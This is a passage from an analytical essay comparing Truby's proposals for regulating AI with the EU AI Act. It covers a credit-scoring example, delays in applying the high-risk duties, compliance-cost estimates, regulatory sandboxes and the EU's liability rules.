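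The company that develops a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, examine the training data for bias, keep technical records, design the system so that a person can oversee it, and monitor it after sale. A bank that uses the system must assign competent staff to oversee it and, for credit scoring, assess the likely effect on people's fundamental rights before first use. But the developer of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance. Among the uses in Annex III, outside assessment currently concerns only biometric systems, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The continual audits Truby proposes would be stricter than self-assessment if the auditors were independent.

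### A refused loan under both schemes

Suppose a woman with a steady income applies for a loan. The bank's software gives her a low score because many borrowers in her postcode have defaulted, and the bank refuses her.

Suppose a bank's software refuses a woman a loan partly because of her postcode. Under Truby's rules, auditors would compare refusals across districts and should notice the pattern. Truby and colleagues also say that customers should know what data a lender used and be able to challenge it, so she would learn that her postcode had counted against her. But the postcode is correct. She objects that it reveals little about her own ability to repay, and she needs someone to look at her income instead. Truby discusses this kind of human review and mentions grievance panels that the law could require companies to set up. The benefit test would help her less. The bank could argue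 that its software brings credit to people who previously had none, which is an aim of SDG 8, and this might be true of the country as a whole even if it were false in her district.

Under the AI Act, the scoring system is high-risk even if an employee confirms every refusal. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard draws this point from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), under which human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. The developer would have had to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. If most people in her district belong to an ethnic minority, the postcode may stand in for ethnicity, and the developer should have found the problem. If the district is merely poor, there may be no unlawful discrimination, and the Act doesn't forbid lenders to use postcodes. She could still require the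 bank to explain what part the score played and the main reasons for its decision, but neither scheme guarantees her the loan.

The outcome changes if the bank offers her the loan but charges more interest because of where she lives. According to William Fry, another law firm, the draft guidelines don't classify systems used only for pricing as high-risk. If the bank kept its pricing software separate from its scoring software, she could pay more because of a model that the Act's high-risk duties didn't cover. Truby's rules would cover the pricing software too, because they apply to all AI.

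At present the high-risk duties would not help her in either case. They were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU's stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, since updated), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI by October 2026.

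Under the amending law, a system already in use by December 2027 will stay exempt until its design changes significantly. A bank that introduces a scoring system in November 2027 could therefore keep using it, and the developer could continue selling the same model to other banks. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

Until then, the applicant has to rely on data protection and anti-discrimination law, and on the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026. The directive gives consumers a right to an explanation and a human review if a lender's assessment involves automated processing. Lending law should therefore give this borrower a remedy a year before the AI law's high-risk rules do, which supports the regulators who prefer to amend financial law. The delay is also a problem for Truby's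 case for acting early, as is Britain's slowness to designate critical third parties. The EU passed its AI law in good time, but the authorities are still waiting for others to finish writing the standards.

### Is Truby's approach risk-based?

Unlike the AI Act, Truby's 2020 proposals are not risk-based. He wants developers to manage risks, and he and his colleagues want legislators to balance those risks against innovation, but a law could do both and still treat a spam filter the same as a credit-scoring system. He comes closest to defining a risk tier when he says that some uses, such as lethal autonomous weapons, may need to be "restricted entirely". Other AI would all be subject to the same principles, audits and benefit test.

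This matters most for harmless software. The developer of the video game has no new duties under the AI Act, but Truby's rules would require certified programmers, continual audits and an argument that the game serves sustainable development. The EU's tiers serve Truby's aim of not deterring innovation better than his own rules do, though the tiers also create gaps such as the one for loan pricing.

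The tiers that Truby and his co-authors describe in their 2021 article on high-risk AI come from the Commission's draft. There is no evidence that his earlier articles influenced the Act. The Commission had already outlined special requirements for high-risk AI in a White Paper in February 2020, the same month a journal accepted the SDG article.

### An eighteenth goal

Zaidan and colleagues' 2026 proposal for an SDG on responsible and inclusive AI aims to combine risk-based regulation with approaches based on principles, rights and ethics. They argue that these four approaches have developed in separate "silos". The OECD principles are an example of the approach based on principles, the GDPR of the one based on rights, and the AI Act of the one based on risk. The goal would apply across all the other SDGs, and governments could adapt it to their own circumstances.

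In one respect this continues the 2020 plan, in which Truby wanted the UN to adopt standards for every country that had signed up to the SDGs, and those countries to enact the standards as national law. A new goal could be the UN's part of that plan. When Truby's research centre in Singapore announced the article by Zaidan and colleagues, it described the goal as a way for states and international organisations to build oversight of AI into existing international law.

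An eighteenth Sustainable Development Goal (SDG 18) would be weaker than a standard, because it would set an aim without specifying what developers must do, and countries report their progress on the SDGs voluntarily. Unless parliaments passed laws to implement it, companies could ignore it as easily as the OECD principles, and the proposal would be a retreat from Truby's call for binding law. The goal is politically feasible largely because governments that fear falling behind in AI could endorse it without committing themselves to much, so their endorsement would be poor evidence that they intended to legislate. The present goals run only to 2030, so a new one would have very few years to produce national laws unless governments carried it over into whatever replaces them.

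## Innovation costs, liability and the sandbox proposal

Truby's rules and the EU's face the same objection, that early regulation imposes certain costs to prevent harms that may never happen. Developers have to pay for staff and testing as soon as the law applies. Small firms suffer most because they need much the same legal advice as large ones but have fewer sales to pay for it. Companies that tried out the draft AI Act in an industry association's exercise worried about liability and about compliance costs they couldn't yet estimate. Many expected to need more than a year to comply after the technical standards were ready, according to DIGITALEUROPE's *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023).

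Exempting small firms would be risky, since a tiny software company can affect millions of people. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) gives this reason for keeping them under the draft Act. Truby and his co-authors answer the objection in their 2021 article and accept much of it.

### Strict liability and small developers

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI. Truby and colleagues replied that strict liability alone would discourage innovation, especially in small firms. Developers can't guard against harm they can't foresee, and nobody can fully predict what a black-box system will do. A large company can absorb a claim that would bankrupt a start-up, and insurance doesn't cover every loss. They thought the rule would amount to a ban on developing systems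 that are hard to test, as The Regulatory Review explains.

The argument about foresight is incomplete, because under fault-based liability the victim bears the loss from unforeseeable harm. The American legal economist Steven Shavell compared fault-based and strict liability in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Both give a company reason to take sensible precautions, but only strict liability also makes it consider whether to offer the product at all, because the company must pay for harm that its precautions don't prevent.

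Suppose a medical system earns its developer €100,000 but causes €150,000 of harm even with every sensible precaution. Under strict liability the developer would lose €50,000 and so would drop the system, which is the right result if nobody else benefits. But if the system is also worth €200,000 to other patients, dropping it costs society a net €150,000. The chilling effect is a real loss when most of the benefit goes to people other than the developer. It is much less worrying for an automated trading system that mainly enriches its owner.

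Parliament had also softened its proposal by capping compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or certain serious non-material harm. The proposal required operators, meaning companies that ran the system or kept control of it in the background, to carry insurance. A developer that sold its software outright would mostly have faced product liability law instead.

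Truby and his co-authors concede that the Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 did not mention strict liability. The Commission had left liability to "distinct future rules". Truby and his co-authors therefore propose combining liability rules with safety rules, which set out what a developer must do before it sells a system.

### Does compliance take 17% of AI investment?

The same confusion affects the main figure in the 2021 article. Truby and colleagues cite an estimate of 17% of AI investment as a cost of liability, but it is the cost of meeting planned requirements on training data, records, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. The estimate, which includes no damages, comes from a study for the Commission by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*.

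Renda and his team imagined an AI system worth €170,000. They estimated that staff time for compliance would cost €10,977 a year. Security tests, extra data and part of an employee's salary brought the total to €29,277, or about 17% of the system's value.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calculated that the Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS, the Brussels research institute that led the original study, objected that this estimate seemed to apply the 17% figure to all AI investment. The study had assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. Even for those, the full 17% applied only to companies that did not yet meet any of the requirements.

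The Commission's own estimate was lower. For a high-risk system worth €170,000, it expected the developer to spend €6,000–7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000–7,500 on verifying compliance. The total would be €9,000–14,500, or roughly 5–9% of the system's value. A bank using such a system to score loan applicants would spend a further €5,000–8,000 a year on human oversight.

These sums exclude the cost of a quality-management system, the procedures and records a company uses to control how it builds its products. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI to have one. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left out this cost because they believed most AI companies already had such a system, while the think tank's author, Ben Mueller, said his figure included it.

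The omission matters most for small firms. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with 50 employees and no quality-management system would spend €216,000–319,000 in its first year to set one up and bring one product to market. That estimate includes outside audits, which the developer of a credit-scoring system doesn't need. Without the audits, the total is about €156,000–231,000, which may be more than the credit-scoring system is worth. The company could spread the set-up cost over later products, but it would still need about €62,000 a year to pay someone to maintain the procedures.

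Most experts at a workshop for the study also thought its wage figure of €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. The burden is probably modest for an established company with good procedures, but it could keep a start-up out of a high-risk market. Some firms told the researchers that they might avoid regulated AI altogether.

Research on the GDPR shows what can happen after a broad technology law takes effect. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the law caused about a third of available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. They mainly compared the periods before and after the law, so other changes in the app market may explain part of the fall. Counting apps also leaves out what users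 gained in privacy. Decarolis and Firullo concluded in *Unlocking Growth*, a broader review for the law firm Clifford Chance, that the GDPR had raised formal privacy standards at a "significant and uneven economic cost".

The GDPR applies to almost any app that handles personal data, so the app study is more relevant as a warning about Truby's 2020 rules than about the risk-based AI Act.

### Testing first and liability later

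Truby's interest in sandboxes began with competition for business. The FCA opened its sandbox in 2016, and other countries soon copied it. In *Fintech and the city*, Truby noted that London had 17 of the world's top 50 fintech firms and argued that Britain might have to offer more to keep its lead after Brexit. He proposed a way for firms to raise money from amateur investors around the world, along with strong protection for clients and investors.

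Three years later he and his co-authors gave the sandbox a different purpose, which was to make strict liability bearable for AI developers. Their proposal works as follows:

1. A developer tests its system under a regulator's supervision before selling it.
2. The results help the regulator decide whether the system is high-risk.
3. The developer corrects any faults and brings the system to market.
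4. Strict liability applies from then on.

Truby and colleagues wanted one sandbox scheme for the whole EU. The draft AI Act already provided for sandboxes, but they objected that developers would remain liable for harm during the tests, which would discourage them from joining. They also argued that national schemes would differ, so a developer's treatment would depend on where it applied, and that a regulator's approval could create false confidence in a system. This last criticism applies to their own plan too, since a customer could easily mistake successful testing for a guarantee of safety.

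Their evidence that sandboxes work comes from the FCA and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Onfido, an early participant in the ICO's sandbox, studied how to reduce bias in software that compares a person's face with an identity document. The FCA reported in 2017 that about 90% of the firms in its first group that had completed tests were moving towards a wider launch. That figure is weak evidence of the sandbox's effect, because the FCA had chosen promising firms.

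Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche (2024) dealt with this problem better in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*. Because firms joined the FCA's sandbox in successive groups, they could compare firms already admitted with those that would join later. Entry raised the amount of capital a firm obtained by 15% and its probability of raising any by 50%. Both groups were eventually admitted, so differences in quality are less likely to explain the result.

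The funding study is good evidence that sandboxes help participating firms, but it doesn't show that the firms' customers were safer. Some investors may have treated admission as an endorsement by the regulator, which is the false confidence that Truby and his co-authors feared. Sandboxes are also expensive for regulators and reach few firms. Buckley et al. (2020) argue that innovation hubs, where regulators advise firms without running a formal trial, provide the same benefits with fewer drawbacks.

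The British evidence also doesn't test the most unusual part of the proposal, the immunity that Truby and his co-authors wanted for AI developers. In its 2015 plan, the FCA said it might promise not to discipline a firm over a test, but this promise would not limit the firm's liability to customers. The firms in the funding study therefore attracted more capital without that immunity.

### Who pays if a test injures someone?

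Suppose a hospital in the sandbox tries software that recommends insulin doses, and a patient falls into a coma after the software recommends too much. If the developer isn't yet liable, the patient may have to prove that the hospital was careless. But if the hospital followed the test plan exactly, nobody would have to pay. Supervision makes such an injury less likely but doesn't compensate the patient.

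EU law already solves this problem for clinical trials by requiring member states to have insurance or a similar arrangement for people injured in them. Ahern (2025) recounts in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that the UK government's chief scientific adviser based the idea of a regulatory sandbox on clinical trials. A sandbox could include the same protection, perhaps with a public fund paying small firms' premiums. This would protect a start-up from ruin without making patients bear the losses from its experiment.

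Classifying a system after testing is sensible if the regulator treats it as high-risk until the results show otherwise, because the stricter duties then still apply before harm occurs. If the system is free of those duties until a test reveals a danger, the proposal weakens the rules meant to prevent harm. Tests also miss rare harms. If a fault seriously injures one user in 10,000, a test with 1,000 users has about a 90% chance of finding no injury. A regulator that relied only on the results would probably put the system in the wrong class. Classifying by intended use is cruder, but a regulator can do it before anyone is exposed to the system.

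Hilary Allen, an American scholar of financial regulation, warned in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2019) that sandboxes could also lead countries to compete for firms by weakening their rules. Truby's 2018 article shows how that pressure works, since he starts from the success of rival sandboxes and asks what more London could offer. The 2021 proposal partly addresses Allen's concern, because a single EU scheme would stop member states from undercutting one another. But the EU would still compete with Britain, Singapore and the United States, and exemption from liability would be a tempting way to attract firms.

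### What became law

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox in operation by 2 August 2026, alone or jointly with other states. But the EU rejected the sandbox's central feature, so participants remain liable under EU and national law for damage to third parties during testing. According to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026), critics still say, as Truby and his co-authors did, that this liability may deter developers. However, authorities may not fine a participant for breaching the Act if it follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith. This protects developers from fines while preserving injured people's right to sue, a better division than the one in the 2021 proposal.

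The Act also doesn't classify systems after testing. Its tiers depend mainly on intended use, and Genicot (2025), in *Implementing AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, infers that the sandboxes are mostly for systems already subject to the Act's requirements. Completing a test doesn't create a legal presumption that the system complies. Ahern thinks this could make the sandboxes unattractive, especially since they can't relax the rules. The lack of a presumption does at least reduce the risk of false confidence.

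The EU compromised on the single scheme by letting the Commission set common procedures while member states run the sandboxes. *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes’ ecosystem* (Longo, Bagni and Seferi, 2025) recommends joint schemes because nearly 30 separate ones would encourage developers to look for the most lenient. Ahern found that member states were still preparing in June 2025. Spain was ahead of most and had already chosen 12 high-risk systems for a pilot. Small firms and start-ups get free access and priority, though they may lack the legal expertise to apply.

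Parliament proposed strict liability for AI operators, the burden that the sandbox was supposed to relieve, but this never became EU law. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have kept fault-based liability but made fault and its effects easier to prove. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw even this proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

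A narrower form of strict liability does apply to defective products. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly includes software and AI, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link.

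The directive also partly addresses the worry about foresight. A developer can usually escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some cases. It can also escape liability by proving that it had not yet put the product on the market or into service, so a patient hurt in an early sandbox test might still have to prove fault under national law.

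The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so someone refused credit by a biased scoring system would have to rely on other laws.
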